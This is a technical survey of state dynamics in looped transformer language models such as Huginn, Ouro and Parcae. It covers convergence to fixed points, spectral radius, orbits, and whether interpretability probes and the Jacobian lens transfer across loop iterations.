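Step size would have been a less reliable test. Ouro's steps also shrink to a low level as the loop continues, but its states don't reach a fixed point. Even steps that shrink toward zero can add up to an unlimited distance, as steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on do.

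### Why input injection helps a loop settle

Architecture accounts for part of the difference between these models. Blayney and colleagues built 12-layer looped models with random weights, using the normalisation schemes of Huginn, Ouro and the retrofitted models, and tested each with and without input injection. None of the designs was stable without injection. Adding it led most of them to stable fixed points, but the Ouro scheme stayed unstable. When they varied the number of layers, some 16-layer models with injection and the retrofitted models' normalisation oscillated instead of settling.

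One of the unstable designs normalised only the input to each half-layer and had no injection. Its states grew without limit, but the design looked stable at first because they had a high cosine similarity to the final state. The similarity was high because each update was tiny compared with the state it was added to, so it hardly changed the state's direction.

To explain why injection helps, Blayney and colleagues start from the loop equation that Prairie and colleagues use for Parcae and leave out its non-linear part:

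x_{t+1} = A x_t + B e

Here x_t is the state and e is again the prelude's output. Any fixed point x* satisfies x* = A x* + B e. Subtracting this from the equation above and repeating gives

x_t − x* = Aᵗ (x_0 − x*)

The difference shrinks to zero from every starting state only if A's spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. The state then converges to x* = (I − A)⁻¹ B e, which depends on the text but not on the random noise the loop started from.

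In this simplified loop, let Δe be the difference that a plural subject makes to e. The corresponding difference between the states converges to (I − A)⁻¹ B Δe, so plurality ends up along a fixed direction, though it may point in other directions before it converges. In the earlier two-dimensional loop with input injection, the feature turned for several iterations before settling at 49 degrees.

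Without injection, a model whose layers only add to the old state has A = I, with a spectral radius of exactly 1, so the linear part does not bring states closer together. A smaller A would make the loop settle, but the information from the text would also fade. Similarly, *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) finds that a looped network without injection either easily reaches fixed points that do not depend on the input or practically never reaches its fixed points.

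In the retrofitted models, A is the half of the adapter matrix that acts on the old state. Blayney and colleagues prove that if A's entries are initialised randomly with a standard deviation below 1/√D, where D is the length of the state, the probability that A's spectral radius is below 1 approaches 1 as D grows. Xavier initialisation, a common way to choose starting weights, gives a spectral radius of about 0.82 by this calculation.

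After training, the radius was 0.48 in the retrofitted Llama, 0.45 in a retrofitted TinyLlama and 0.52 in a retrofitted OLMo-2. In the linear equation, a radius of 0.5 shrinks the distance to the fixed point by a factor of about a thousand in ten iterations. Huginn's radius was lower, at 0.24, but Blayney and colleagues warn that the linear analysis does not hold for Huginn or Ouro, because both normalise the state itself. Huginn's radius therefore describes one of its matrices but can't explain why its states settle.

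Training does not always keep the radius below 1. Prairie and colleagues found that A had learned a radius of 1 or more in the unconstrained runs whose states exploded. Parcae avoids this by using a diagonal A whose entries are exponentials of negative numbers, so they always lie between 0 and 1.

### What the linear part leaves out

Near a fixed point, a small difference between two states evolves according to the Jacobian of the full loop, which is A plus the derivative of the non-linear part. The difference shrinks to zero if the spectral radius of this Jacobian is below 1. A spectral radius below 1 for A alone therefore does not guarantee that the loop converges.

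In *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, Buehlmaier (2026) compared A with the full Jacobian in small models based on Parcae. With random weights and every diagonal entry of A set to 0.3, the full Jacobian had an average spectral radius of 0.84. An error multiplied by 0.3 each iteration shrinks a hundredfold in about 4 iterations, but at 0.84 it takes about 26.

Buehlmaier proves that keeping A's radius below 1 bounds the states and that a fixed point exists, but the loop may never reach it. With A set to 0.9, two of ten randomly initialised models had not settled after 20,000 iterations. In a larger test with 100 random starts at each width, the share that failed to settle rose from 17–20% in narrower models to 29% in models with 256-dimensional states.

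Even if a model settles, its fixed point may not contain the information a researcher is looking for. Buehlmaier trained a 32-dimensional model to copy a symbol from the start of a sequence to the end. Each token could attend only to itself and the token before it, so the symbol had to move along one position per iteration. Training always used eight iterations. It made the model's fixed point more stable, lowering the spectral radius from 0.84 to about 0.72. But the model answered correctly only within a few iterations of the eighth, and it had lost the answer by the time its state settled. A probe fitted on the settled state might therefore miss the symbol, even though the model solves the task at eight iterations.

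This is a toy model on a task that suits a travelling signal, so large models may not behave the same way. Huginn clearly retains some useful content at its fixed point, since its benchmark scores hold up after many iterations. Still, the experiment shows that convergence doesn't guarantee useful content.

### A controlled test of the spectral radius

Huginn, Ouro and Parcae differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of stability. Blayney and colleagues therefore trained several versions of a 140-million-parameter Parcae in which a single number, ρ, replaced the matrix A. They set ρ to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, and also trained a version with Parcae's usual learned matrix. The number of iterations in training varied around a mean of eight and never exceeded 16.

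They then ran the models for up to 128 iterations. At ρ = 1.0, the states kept growing and predictions became worse outside the range of depths used in training. How widely the layers spread their attention also changed considerably from iteration 16. At ρ = 0.25, the spread of attention stayed close to its iteration 16 level through iteration 128, and the length of the states and the quality of the predictions remained steady.

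Because the recipe was otherwise nearly the same, this is good evidence that ρ caused the difference. It is weaker evidence about features, because Blayney and colleagues did not measure feature directions. It is reasonable to expect a probe from iteration 16 to work at iteration 100 in the model with ρ = 0.25, but it is hard to predict whether the probe would fail in the model with ρ = 1.0. If the states only grew, that would be drift, and rescaling them might correct for it, but the changes in attention suggest that something else is happening too.

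### Training a loop to settle

Whether the same design settles can depend on how it is trained. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Huginn-style models with exactly five loop iterations and then ran them with 64. The longer run raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by more than 25% when training had backpropagated gradients through all five iterations, but by at most 2% when it had done so through only the last two.

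The likely reason is that the second method takes the state after iteration 3 as given and trains the block to improve it. The first method can train all five iterations together as a sequence that works only at that length. Varying the number of iterations during training also discourages such sequences, because the loss then rises if the state drifts after the usual stopping point.

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, go further and train for the equilibrium itself. In their Attractor Models, an ordinary transformer proposes a first guess, y_0, and a separate module refines it:

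y_{t+1} = T(y_t + y_0)

As in a deep equilibrium model, a solver looks for the point where y stops changing, and the training loss is applied at that point. Adding y_0 at every step serves as input injection. In a 60-million-parameter version, 99.7% of tokens converged within the step limit when y_0 was added at every step, compared with 12.4% when it was only the starting point.

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad suggest that training for equilibrium also favours stable loops, because the exact gradient contains the factor (I − J)⁻¹, which becomes ill-conditioned when J is close to instability. This may be true of the exact gradient, but it can't directly explain their language models, which they trained with an approximation that drops this factor to save compute.

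Unlike the original deep equilibrium models, Attractor Models keep every y_t in the same space as the output word vectors. This matters for interpretability because a single matrix can turn the first guess, the equilibrium and anything in between into predictions. After training, the first guess is already near the equilibrium. A 140-million-parameter Attractor Model that skips the refinement predicts at least as well as a Parcae model of the same size after eight iterations.

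Convergence to a fixed point is probably the most favourable case for stable directions. The states follow a short path, and a feature that affects the next word must lie where the output matrix can read it at both the start and the end. Features that the output matrix does not read are less constrained, and the published experiments do not track them.

### Tokens settle at different iterations

In the looped model Huginn, tokens in the same text converged at different iterations. Huang and colleagues tracked how much each token's state changed per iteration, and counted a token as converged once the change fell below 2% and stayed there. Later tokens sometimes converged before earlier ones, and a token's position was only weakly related to when it converged (rank correlation 0.14).

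Saying that a model "has converged by iteration 12" is therefore misleading. At that iteration, a probe's training data may mix settled tokens with others that are still changing. A transferred probe could have high average accuracy because most tokens had settled, yet fail on the few that needed more iterations, which could easily be the ones a researcher cares about most. Splitting the test results by the iteration at which each token converges would reveal this.

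Features can also change while the state stays within a 2% threshold. Suppose a state has length 100, and the average states for plural and singular subjects are 2 apart. The state can then move by almost the whole size of the plurality feature at each iteration and still pass the test. A better test would compare the movement along the directions of interest with the size of the feature.

### What convergence implies for feature directions

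Once a token's state has settled, a given layer receives the same vector on every later iteration, so a probe or sparse autoencoder fitted there will give the same result at iteration 40 as at iteration 30. Huginn's shared block has four layers, so four sets of these tools could cover every iteration after convergence. But this transfer is trivial, since the input is identical, and isn't evidence that the network would keep a feature in the same direction if the rest of the state changed.

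Convergence to a fixed point also doesn't guarantee that a tool fitted after one layer of the block will work after another. Suppose the first of two layers rotates the plurality direction by 90 degrees and the second rotates it back. The states after each layer could stop changing across iterations, yet the plurality direction after the first layer would still be perpendicular to the one after the second. Blayney and colleagues plot the retrofitted Llama's states in two dimensions and find a similar pattern, a closed path that passes through a separate fixed point for each layer and repeats at every iteration. A tool fitted after the third layer should therefore be compared with the third layer at other iterations, not with the fourth layer in the same iteration.

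Knowing the fixed point reveals almost nothing about feature directions before convergence, because the state can reach it along many paths. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) considers loops that oscillate around a fixed point as they approach it, and proves that damping can remove the oscillation without moving the fixed point. Standard damping mixes the old state with the block's output. In the two-dimensional loop with ρ = 0.8, a difference between two tokens turns by 60 degrees per iteration. Averaging the old state and the output reduces this to 26 degrees. With injection, the feature ends up along the same direction in both loops, but a probe trained at iteration 1 would work much better at iteration 2 in the damped loop.

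Input injection may not keep features in fixed directions during this period, even though the same encoded text enters at every iteration, because the old state may contain a component along the encoded text that strengthens or cancels the injection. Huang and colleagues remove this component before adding the text, so the block always receives the text at the same strength and in the same direction. In their models, this lowered perplexity by 0.3–1.4% compared with Parcae's method. However, it fixes only one direction for each token, at the entrance to the block. The layers can still move that information elsewhere, and the method doesn't fix the direction of features that the loop computes itself.

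When a token attends to earlier ones, it reads vectors called keys and values, which the model computes from the earlier tokens' states. At iteration 1, it normally reads the keys and values from iteration 1. Huang and colleagues also report that if it instead reads those from the final iteration at every iteration, Huginn's accuracy on school mathematics problems barely changes, while Ouro's collapses. So Huginn's first iterations can at least tolerate information in the form that its last iteration produces, though this may not mean that early and late iterations share a basis.

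The early iterations may not be using the late keys and values correctly, however. If the loop converges to the same fixed point from many starting states, later iterations will erase mistakes made in the first few. Huang and colleagues' proof for the limiting case relies on this property. The final accuracy would then be almost the same whether or not the early iterations used the late keys and values correctly. To tell the difference, one would have to examine the early iterations themselves, where much of the useful change takes place. In Blayney and colleagues' tests, probes for the answers to science questions improved sharply over about the first ten of Huginn's iterations and then levelled off.

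## States that circle or keep moving

A few states in looped models move periodically. When Huginn processes school mathematics problems, the states of roughly two tokens in every 10,000 never settle, and about half of those circle a closed path. Ouro's states also fail to settle, but they drift instead of circling. Neither finding shows that a feature direction turns, because the measurements are of whole states, not the features within them.

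### The oscillation in ALBERT

In the earliest of these reports, Lan and colleagues wrote that the states of their model, ALBERT, were "oscillating rather than converging", unlike those of deep equilibrium models, which reach a fixed point.

Their evidence is two curves that show the distance and the angle between the state entering each of ALBERT-large's 24 layers and the state leaving it. Both curves are lower and smoother than BERT-large's, but neither reaches zero by the last layer.

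So ALBERT's state is still moving when the network stops. Oscillation is a stronger claim, because it means the state returns to earlier positions. A state that moved steadily in one direction would also produce curves above zero, and so would a state that needed 40 layers to settle. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing layers that are further apart. A state with a period of six layers, for example, would be closer at layer 18 to its position at layer 12 than to its position at layer 15. The published curves compare only neighbouring states, so ALBERT is weak evidence for periodic movement.

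### Limit cycles

A loop that never reaches a fixed point can still become predictable by entering a limit cycle, in which the state repeats a fixed sequence of positions and states that start nearby are drawn into the same sequence. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) defines a model as path independent if, for a given input, it reaches the same long-run behaviour from every starting state, whether that is a fixed point or a limit cycle. For example, the loop x → (x + 1)/2 is path independent because it approaches 1 from any starting value, while x → x + 1 is not, because its position always depends on where it started.

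The two-dimensional rotation with ρ = 1 is not path independent either, because each starting state circles at its own distance from the centre. A small push moves the state permanently onto a different circle. No linear loop can have a limit cycle, because any linear loop that draws states together draws them to a single point. A limit cycle in a transformer must therefore involve the non-linear part of the block.

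Anil and colleagues measure path independence with an asymptotic alignment score. They run the model on two inputs until it reaches a solution for each, then run it again with each input starting from the other's solution. The score is the average cosine similarity between each input's first and second solutions. On tasks such as solving mazes larger than those in training, models with higher scores made better use of extra iterations.

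The score is harder to interpret when a model has a limit cycle. Two runs can reach the same cycle but stop at different points on it, which lowers the cosine even though the long-run behaviour is the same. The same problem affects any measurement of features on a cycle.

### Orbits and sliders in Huginn

Geiping and colleagues found the clearest examples of periodic movement by plotting the paths of individual tokens in Huginn. They ran principal component analysis (PCA) on the states of all the tokens in a text, across all iterations, to find the perpendicular directions along which those states vary most. They then plotted each token's path along the first six directions, two at a time.

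The states at many tokens went straight to a fixed point, including those at simple tokens in a question about Goethe's *Faust*. Another question was about how many dozen eggs Claire would eat in four weeks if she had a 3-egg omelette every morning. The state at the token "3" soon began to circle in all three plots, which Geiping and colleagues call an orbit. They also often saw orbits at words such as "makes" and "thinks", which shape the structure of the answer.

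They call a second kind of path a slider. In their example, a user asked for help making a bomb and complained of having been wronged at school. At the token "wrong", the state drifted noticeably in a single direction.

Geiping and colleagues suggest that orbits could play a role similar to the periodic patterns found in ordinary transformers trained on arithmetic, and that a slider could count iterations. They did not test either idea. A counter would be useful because Huginn receives no input giving the iteration number. But every token goes through the same number of iterations, so it is odd that only a few tokens would have a counter.

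The orbits do not seem to come from the random noise that starts Huginn's loop. When Geiping and colleagues restarted selected tokens from up to five different noise vectors, each token's paths quickly converged to the same fixed point or orbit. Plots of the first 40 PCA directions showed this convergence, which is what one would expect of a limit cycle.

The plot shows that the state at the token "3" circles, which is less specific than the caption's description of the model as "rotating the number three". That state also contains information about the token's position, the surrounding sentence and anything else the model has computed by then. Any of this could be circling while the representation of the number stays still. Showing that the number itself rotates would require comparing these states with those from the same question about a different number of eggs.

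### How often states fail to settle

Blayney and colleagues wrote an algorithm to find orbits and sliders automatically, and ran it on every token in the test set of GSM8K, the collection of school mathematics problems used in many of the experiments above. It works as follows:

1. Run the model for 128 iterations. For each token, compute the cosine between the state after each iteration and the state after the last one.
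2. If at least 90% of these cosines are 0.95 or higher, label the token a fixed point.
3. Otherwise, subtract any straight-line trend from the sequence of cosines and use a Fourier transform to find its strongest regular oscillation. If this swings by at least 0.05 from trough to peak and completes at least two cycles, label the token an orbit.
4. If the token is not an orbit but the trend rises by more than 0.05 over the whole run, label it a slider.
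5. Label anything else unknown.

The results depended on the system prompt, the instructions placed before the question. The table shows the share of tokens that did not reach a fixed point and the share of questions with at least one such token.

| System prompt | Huginn, tokens | Huginn, questions | Retrofitted Llama, tokens | Retrofitted Llama, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 0.76% | 0.00% | 0.08% |
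| Short mathematics prompt | 0.01% | 0.45% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Long persona prompt | 0.14% | 2.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Padding of the same length | 0.05% | 0.83% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The long persona prompt, which Geiping and colleagues used for their orbit plots, tells Huginn that it is a careful and deliberate assistant. Nearly all the unsettled tokens with this prompt were orbits. Replacing each of the prompt's tokens with meaningless padding removed most of the effect, so the prompt's length does not fully explain it. Of the 1,319 test questions, about 37 contained an unsettled token with the persona prompt, compared with about ten without any prompt. The retrofitted Llama had only one such question.

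Blayney and colleagues warn that the percentages vary a lot with the thresholds, which they chose by looking at the paths and checking that the labels seemed right. But under all the settings they tried, unsettled tokens were rare and the persona prompt made them more common.

The thresholds also make the algorithm miss small movements. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees, so a state can keep circling within that angle and still count as a fixed point. A circle centred 100 units from the origin, and perpendicular to the line from the origin to its centre, can have a radius of up to 16 units. The figure of 0.02% therefore counts only tokens with large movements. The algorithm could miss changes in smaller features, as could the 2% test for convergence.

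Some sliders may just be slow to converge. A token that takes 20 of the 128 iterations to come within 18 degrees of its final state fails the fixed-point test. Its cosines also rise over the run, so the algorithm could label it a slider even if it stays still afterwards. Huginn normalises its state after every iteration, which limits the state's length, so no slider can keep moving in a straight line forever.

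Blayney and colleagues repeated the plot for the egg question with the states between Huginn's layers and found orbits there too. The state was therefore following two cycles at once, a short one through the layers of the block and a longer one over many iterations. Across the whole test set, though, a token that orbited after one layer often counted as a fixed point after another. The proof about cyclic fixed points shows that if all the tokens' states had really settled after one layer, they would have settled after every layer. The mixed labels probably mean that some orbits were wide enough to cross the threshold after one layer but not after another.

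These orbits had little visible effect on attention. In the question with Huginn's widest orbit, the share of attention heads that focused heavily on the first token varied somewhat, but two other measures of how the layers distributed their attention stayed broadly the same. The orbit may not affect what the attention heads read. But the measures average over every token in the question, so they could also miss a change at one or two tokens.

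### Ouro beyond its fourth iteration

Ouro normally stops after four iterations, so a longer cycle could never finish in ordinary use. Blayney and colleagues ran it much further. Each layer's attention patterns stayed similar over the first eight iterations but changed continually after that. The sequence of attention behaviour across the block, from first layer to last, also became very different from the sequence within Ouro's trained range. In the retrofitted Llama, each layer soon reached a steady pattern and kept it.

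Ouro's lack of input injection may contribute to this. Anil and colleagues point out that a path-independent loop without injection would lose the information in its input, so Ouro can retain information about the text only if its later states depend on its initial state. Ouro also doesn't receive the text again at each iteration, so it can't use it to correct errors that build up.

Ouro's answers get worse as its states drift. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested it at 4, 8 and 16 iterations in *Rectifying Latent Dynamics inside Looped Transformers*. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the smaller Ouro model's score fell from 44.0 to 35.8 to 16.7, and the larger model's fell from 53.1 at 4 iterations to 35.6 at 16. The smaller model's score fell less on WinoGrande, a test of common sense with two possible answers, from 71.8 to 65.6. On GSM8K, its score fell by 93.4% between 8 and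 16 iterations.

Liu and colleagues describe the late movement as persistent and random. Ouro's loop is deterministic, so "random" can only mean that the paths look irregular. They drew the paths with t-SNE, which keeps neighbouring points together but does not preserve distances or angles. Such plots can show that a state keeps moving, but they don't reliably show whether the movement is periodic.

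They then trained small networks to control the loop, leaving Ouro's own weights unchanged. One network scales each update up or down, and another corrects its direction. They also capped the size of the updates. With all three changes, the smaller model scored 43.4 on TriviaQA at both 4 and 16 iterations. In a separate test without the cap, the GSM8K score stayed fairly steady with scaling alone, at 45.6 after 4 iterations and 42.8 after 16, but fell from 50.7 to 5.2 with direction correction alone. With both networks, it was about 72 at each depth. The size of the late updates seems to be an important part of the problem.

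The scores could mean that the answer turns away from the direction that Ouro's output layer reads, or that the later iterations erase the answer. Training a new probe on the unmodified model at iteration 16 would help to decide between these explanations. If the probe could recover the answers that the output layer gets wrong, the information would still be there in another form. The next step would be to compare the new probe's direction with the old one.

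### Steps that shrink and change direction

A third kind of evidence is the angle between consecutive steps. Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, trained a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2. Unlike Huginn or Ouro, it has three separate loops in sequence. The first repeats layer 4, the second repeats layers 5 and 6 together, and the third repeats layer 7.

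For each loop, they measured the steps Δ_k = h_{k+1} − h_k, which became much shorter within 5 to 10 iterations. The state moved more between loops than within them, and the paper's title refers to these two scales of movement. Each loop has its own weights, so weight sharing gives no reason to expect a feature to keep its direction from one loop to the next.

Pappone and colleagues also report that successive steps became "increasingly orthogonal" during training, and they describe the path as a spiral. In the later stages of training, the cosine between successive steps was about 0.5 to 0.65, a turn of roughly 49 to 60 degrees. Fully orthogonal steps would have a cosine of 0.

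A spiral and the two-dimensional loop that turns by 60 degrees per iteration would both produce such a cosine, but so would a path that zigzags along a straight line. For example, if every step is the sum of a constant push and an equally long push in a new, unrelated direction, successive steps have a cosine of 0.5, although the state never turns back.

Comparing steps that are further apart would distinguish the two cases. On a circle with 60-degree turns, the cosine is −0.5 for steps two iterations apart and −1 for steps three apart. On the zigzag path, the cosine stays at 0.5 at any distance. *Loop-μP* found positive correlations between nearly all pairs of steps in its looped models. That pattern looks more like the zigzag, though those models may not behave like this one.

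Pappone and colleagues also cite the spiral as the reason for their new stopping rule, which ends the loop once the difference between successive steps, ‖Δ_k − Δ_{k−1}‖, has been below a threshold twice in a row. As they loosened the threshold, the time per token fell from about 580 to 360 milliseconds with almost no loss in prediction quality. With a rule based only on step length, predictions became much less accurate at loose thresholds.

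They argue that their measure drops when the spiral becomes regular. But if successive steps are equally long and 60 degrees apart, the difference between them is as long as each step, so a regular spiral would not trigger the rule until its steps were already short. The rule also waits for two small values in a row, which may account for part of the improvement, so its success is not strong evidence for a spiral.

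Pappone and colleagues note that they studied only one small model and averaged over tokens, but they found that the updates keep changing direction as they shrink, which updates along a single line would not explain.

### When a circling state means a turning feature

Whether a feature turns with an orbit depends on how the orbit represents it. Take a state that moves around a circle by an angle ω per iteration. In the plane of the circle, its position at iteration t is

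h_t = c + r (cos(ωt + φ), sin(ωt + φ))

where c is the centre, r is the radius, and φ is the phase, which sets how far around the circle the state begins.

Suppose the states for plural and singular tokens move in circles with different centres but the same radius and phase. Subtracting one state from the other leaves only the difference between the centres, which is constant, so the feature keeps its direction even though both states are circling.

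If the tokens differ in radius, the difference between them points outward from the centre and turns by ω per iteration. If they differ in phase, the difference between them turns at the same rate. In either case, a probe fitted at one iteration would fail and recover once per cycle, as in the two-dimensional loop.

This also assumes that tokens with the same property are at the same point on the circle at the same time. Suppose plural tokens have larger circles than singular ones, but both groups are scattered evenly around their circles. The average plural state and the average singular state are then both at the centre, and no linear probe in that plane can tell the groups apart at any iteration, although a probe that measures distance from the centre can.

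Some small transformers trained on arithmetic represent numbers as angles on a circle, which makes it more plausible that the feature for the token "3" changes direction across iterations. If Huginn's orbits worked the same way, "3" and "4" would have different phases, and the vector between them would rotate. If the orbits had some other function, the number could lie along a fixed direction.

### How to test for a turning feature

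A researcher could start with Huginn and the long persona prompt, since that combination produced the most orbits. They could take questions in which a number token orbits and copy each one with a different number, such as four eggs instead of three. The test should use only pairs in which both versions orbit with about the same period.

Both versions should start from the same random noise. Otherwise they might reach the same orbit at different points, and the difference between their states would change direction across iterations even if the number had no effect on the orbit. At each iteration t, the average difference between the "four" and "three" states gives a direction v_t for the change in number. The researcher would then compute the cosine between v_t and v_s for every pair of late iterations t and s.

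The cosine should stay high throughout if the feature keeps its direction, but if the feature turns with the orbit, the cosine should fall as the iterations get further apart and rise again after each full period. To allow for noise, the researcher should estimate v_t separately from two halves of the data. The cosine between the two estimates at the same iteration shows how high the cosines between different iterations could reasonably be.

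The roughly 37 questions that Blayney and colleagues found would probably be too few, particularly once sorted by period. But it would be easy to write more of the same kind and keep the ones that produce orbits.

A pattern in the cosines would not show that the model uses the direction, so the last step is to intervene. The researcher could add v_60 to the state in the "three" version at iteration 60 and check whether the answer moves towards the one for four eggs. If the feature has turned by 180 degrees half a period later, adding v_60 at that later iteration should move the answer the other way.

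## How content crosses from one iteration to the next

One way to test for a change of basis is to make a small change to the state in one iteration and follow it into the next. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, used derivatives to follow such changes through Ouro-2.6B and Huginn-0125. In Ouro, a concept could be present in two consecutive iterations even though the average linear map between them did not carry it across. In Huginn, small changes carried over to the next iteration but faded within about two iterations.

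### The Jacobian lens

Researchers at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in 2026 to read states in the middle of an ordinary language model. It uses the matrix

J_v = E[∂h_t / ∂h_v]

Here v and t are the numbers of two virtual layers, with t the later one (not a feature direction and an iteration). The matrix ∂h_t/∂h_v is the Jacobian of the later state with respect to the earlier one, and E is an average over many prompts and token positions. Multiplying a small change at layer v by J_v gives the expected change at layer t. This average linear map is called the transport from v to t.

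A researcher reads a state as words by multiplying it by J_v and then applying the model's output layer. The older logit lens skips the multiplication. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that this is the same as setting J_v to the identity matrix, so it assumes that a concept already lies along the direction it will have at the output. The Jacobian lens does not need this assumption. It also gives every word a direction at layer v. If u is the output layer's vector for "Italy", changing the state along J_vᵀu is, on average, the most effective way to raise the score for "Italy" at layer t.

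In the two-dimensional loop from earlier, the Jacobian over one iteration is ρR(60°) for every state, because the constant push b disappears when we take the derivative. Multiplying by it rotates the plurality direction by the correct 60°. A change of basis that is the same for every prompt therefore does not stop the Jacobian lens from working.

A change of basis that varies from prompt to prompt does. Suppose the block turned the plane by 60 degrees on half of all prompts and by −60 degrees on the other half. The average of these two rotations is half the identity matrix, which shrinks every change and never turns one. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, warn that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. For a direction d of length 1, they show that

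‖J_v d‖ = a · p · c

where a is the average size of the response, p measures how well the responses agree across token positions, and c measures how well they agree across contexts. Both p and c lie between 0 and 1. In the example with two rotations, a and p are 1 but c is only 0.5. The lens therefore favours directions that the network treats in the same way everywhere, and these may account for a very small part of the state. Averaging over positions has its own cost. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that a small number of pairs of token positions account for most of the effect, so the other pairs mainly add noise.

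### Fitting the lens to a loop

To use the lens on a looped model, Wang and Reid unroll the loop into an ordinary network with one layer for each virtual layer. Ouro-2.6B then has 192 layers, and Huginn has 68 when run for 16 iterations. For comparison, they used Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary language model with 64 unshared layers. They ran all three models on the same 1,000 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens each and left the first 16 tokens out of the averages.

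Unrolling needs care because mistakes may not cause an error. A standard tool for recording states keeps only the last execution of each layer. Huginn's code can also run its iterations without tracking gradients, which makes every derivative through the loop zero. Wang and Reid checked for both problems. They also gave Huginn a repeatable starting state so that they would not average over different noise as well as different text.

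The first maps used the final virtual layer as the target t for every source layer, as one would in an ordinary model. They worked badly for both looped models, and in Ouro's first three iterations the lens mostly produced punctuation. Additional maps, fitted with the ends of individual iterations as targets, produced sensible words.

Long-distance maps are weak in all of these models. Wang and Reid measure the size of a map as ‖J‖/√D, where D is the length of the state, so a map that copied every change exactly would score 1. Ouro's average map scored 1.24 one layer before its target and 0.13–0.3 when the target was more than an iteration away. Qwen's scored 0.46 over 39 layers, and at that distance the lens's top token matched Qwen's actual prediction only 2% of the time. Comparisons between models therefore need to use similar distances. A map with a low score may still carry particular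 concepts well.

### The boundary between Ouro's iterations

Deep supervision trains Ouro's output layer to read the state at the end of each iteration. Wang and Reid tested how well it does this by comparing its predictions after each iteration with the final ones. The KL divergence between the two, which is zero when they are identical, was 1.7 nats after iteration 1, 0.5 after iteration 2 and 0.1 after iteration 3. After iteration 3, the most likely token matched the final one 92% of the time.

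The states just before a boundary are less readable. One layer before the end of iteration 4, the difference was 0.8 nats and the most likely token matched 71% of the time. The state at the end of iteration 3 gave better predictions, although it came 47 layers earlier. The last layer of the block evidently does much to put the state into a form that the output layer can use.

The next iteration receives the state in this same form. In *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) found that Ouro normalises the state at the end of every iteration with the same module that prepares it for the output layer. They removed this normalisation from all iterations except the last, so the path to the output layer stayed the same and only the input to the next iteration changed. On a logic-circuit evaluation task where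 guessing gives 50%, the unmodified Ouro-2.6B got 64% right after four iterations. The modified one got 0%, because its most likely token was no longer one of the two possible answers. A new linear probe trained on the modified states did little better than chance.

The state's length stayed within about twice its value after one iteration, so length was not the problem. The normalisation isn't essential in itself, because Viakhirev and colleagues trained 19-million-parameter models from scratch without it, and these did at least as well as models trained with it. The block seems to need the state in whichever form it was trained on.

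Still, a state that predicts the next token well may contain much more than the prediction. *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that training the output of every iteration controls only the parts of the state that affect the output. In its experiments, the output layer read a normalised state, so the state's length could drift by orders of magnitude without directly affecting the training loss. Ouro avoids this problem by normalising the state before passing it to the next iteration, but its boundary states could still hold other information along directions that barely affect the next-token prediction.

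### Following "Italy" across the boundary

Wang and Reid tested whether a concept crosses the boundary with the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". The word "Italy" is not in the prompt, but a model has to infer the country to answer correctly. They took a state in which the lens could already detect Italy, multiplied it by the average map to a later layer, and checked whether Italy was still recoverable. They also confirmed that the model's actual state at the later layer represented Italy.

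| Transport | Layers crossed | Cosine with the actual later state | Italy recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle layers to target | 39 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Ouro, middle layers to the end of the same iteration | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | Yes |
| Ouro, middle of iteration 2 to middle of iteration 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | No |

Across the boundary between iterations, the transported state's component along Italy was only about a tenth of the actual state's, no larger than for unrelated concepts. The state as a whole kept 27–46% of its size. Ouro's map across the boundary matched the later state better overall than Qwen's map did, but only Qwen's carried the Italy component.

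Wang and Reid conclude that each iteration decodes its results into a form close to output tokens, and that the next iteration re-encodes them nonlinearly. This is more than a strict change of basis. If iteration 3 represented Italy along the same rotated version of iteration 2's direction for every prompt, the average map would include that rotation and carry Italy into iteration 3.

The failure could have other causes, though. The derivative on each prompt might carry Italy across the boundary, but along a different direction each time, so that the contributions cancel in the average. Iteration 3 might also recompute Italy from "boot" and "currency" without using the earlier result. Ouro has no input injection, so anything that iteration 3 represents must come from the boundary states of the prompt's tokens, but those states could carry the clues instead of the answer. Checking the derivative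 for the riddle itself would help separate these explanations, because it shows whether a small change along Italy crosses the boundary on that prompt.

The test is also small, covering one concept in one prompt across one boundary. Within Ouro, the successful transports covered at most 23 layers and the failed ones at least 32, so distance could explain some of the difference. Qwen's success over 39 layers makes this less likely, but Qwen is a different and much larger model.

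These results are compatible with Kirin's finding that some probes work across Ouro's iterations. A probe compares the same layer in two iterations, whereas transport follows a change through all the layers in between. The direction representing Italy could be nearly the same halfway through iteration 2 and halfway through iteration 3, even if the state is very different at the boundary between them.

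### How Huginn keeps its content

Huginn passes its state directly from one iteration to the next and does not have to predict tokens from it in between. For a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, the lens could detect "Tokyo" by iteration 2 or 3 and at every later stage through iteration 16. Wang and Reid take this as evidence that Ouro loses content at the boundary because of decoding and re-encoding, since looping alone does not remove content in Huginn.

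But Huginn's average maps also fail after about two iterations. A change made in the middle of the loop shrinks to less than 0.06 on the size measure within four or five iterations. So Tokyo stays readable for much longer than the average map can carry a change. Huginn's maps do carry content across iteration boundaries, but these come every four layers, so two iterations cover only eight layers, fewer than the 23 over which Ouro's maps carried Italy.

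The encoded text is the exception. A change to the output of the prelude's second layer has a size of 0.54–0.77 at every target, even late ones, because Huginn injects that output again at each iteration. This suggests that the input keeps regenerating the content. Wang and Reid tested this with two experiments.

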